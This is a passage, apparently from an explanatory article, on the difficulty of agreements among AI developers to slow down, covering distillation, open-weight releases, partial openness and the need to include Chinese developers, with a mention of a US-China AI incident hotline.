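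Some copying happens through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but says it has never wanted to ban open-weight models. Stopping distillation would help an agreement last longer. It would also protect Anthropic's sales, so open-weight developers have reason to be suspicious of both the crackdown and the agreement.

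Open-weight developers also make an agreement to slow down harder to maintain. If one of them releases a model that reaches the capability limit the members agreed on, the members can no longer keep that capability from spreading. They can still avoid building something more dangerous, but each will face pressure to raise the limit before customers leave for the free model.

In Gan's model, openness could also slow a race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each company's research would make every company's AI more dangerous, including its own. Companies would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real developers publish only part of what they know, often months later, and many publish a model's files without explaining how they trained it. This partial openness helps outsiders catch up without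 removing the reward for being first.

Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement would probably have to include Chinese developers. An agreement among American companies could still give safety researchers a few more months, or give the US government a tested inspection method to offer China in negotiations. So far, the White House has taken the smaller step of arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which could help in an emergency but does not limit what either side builds.
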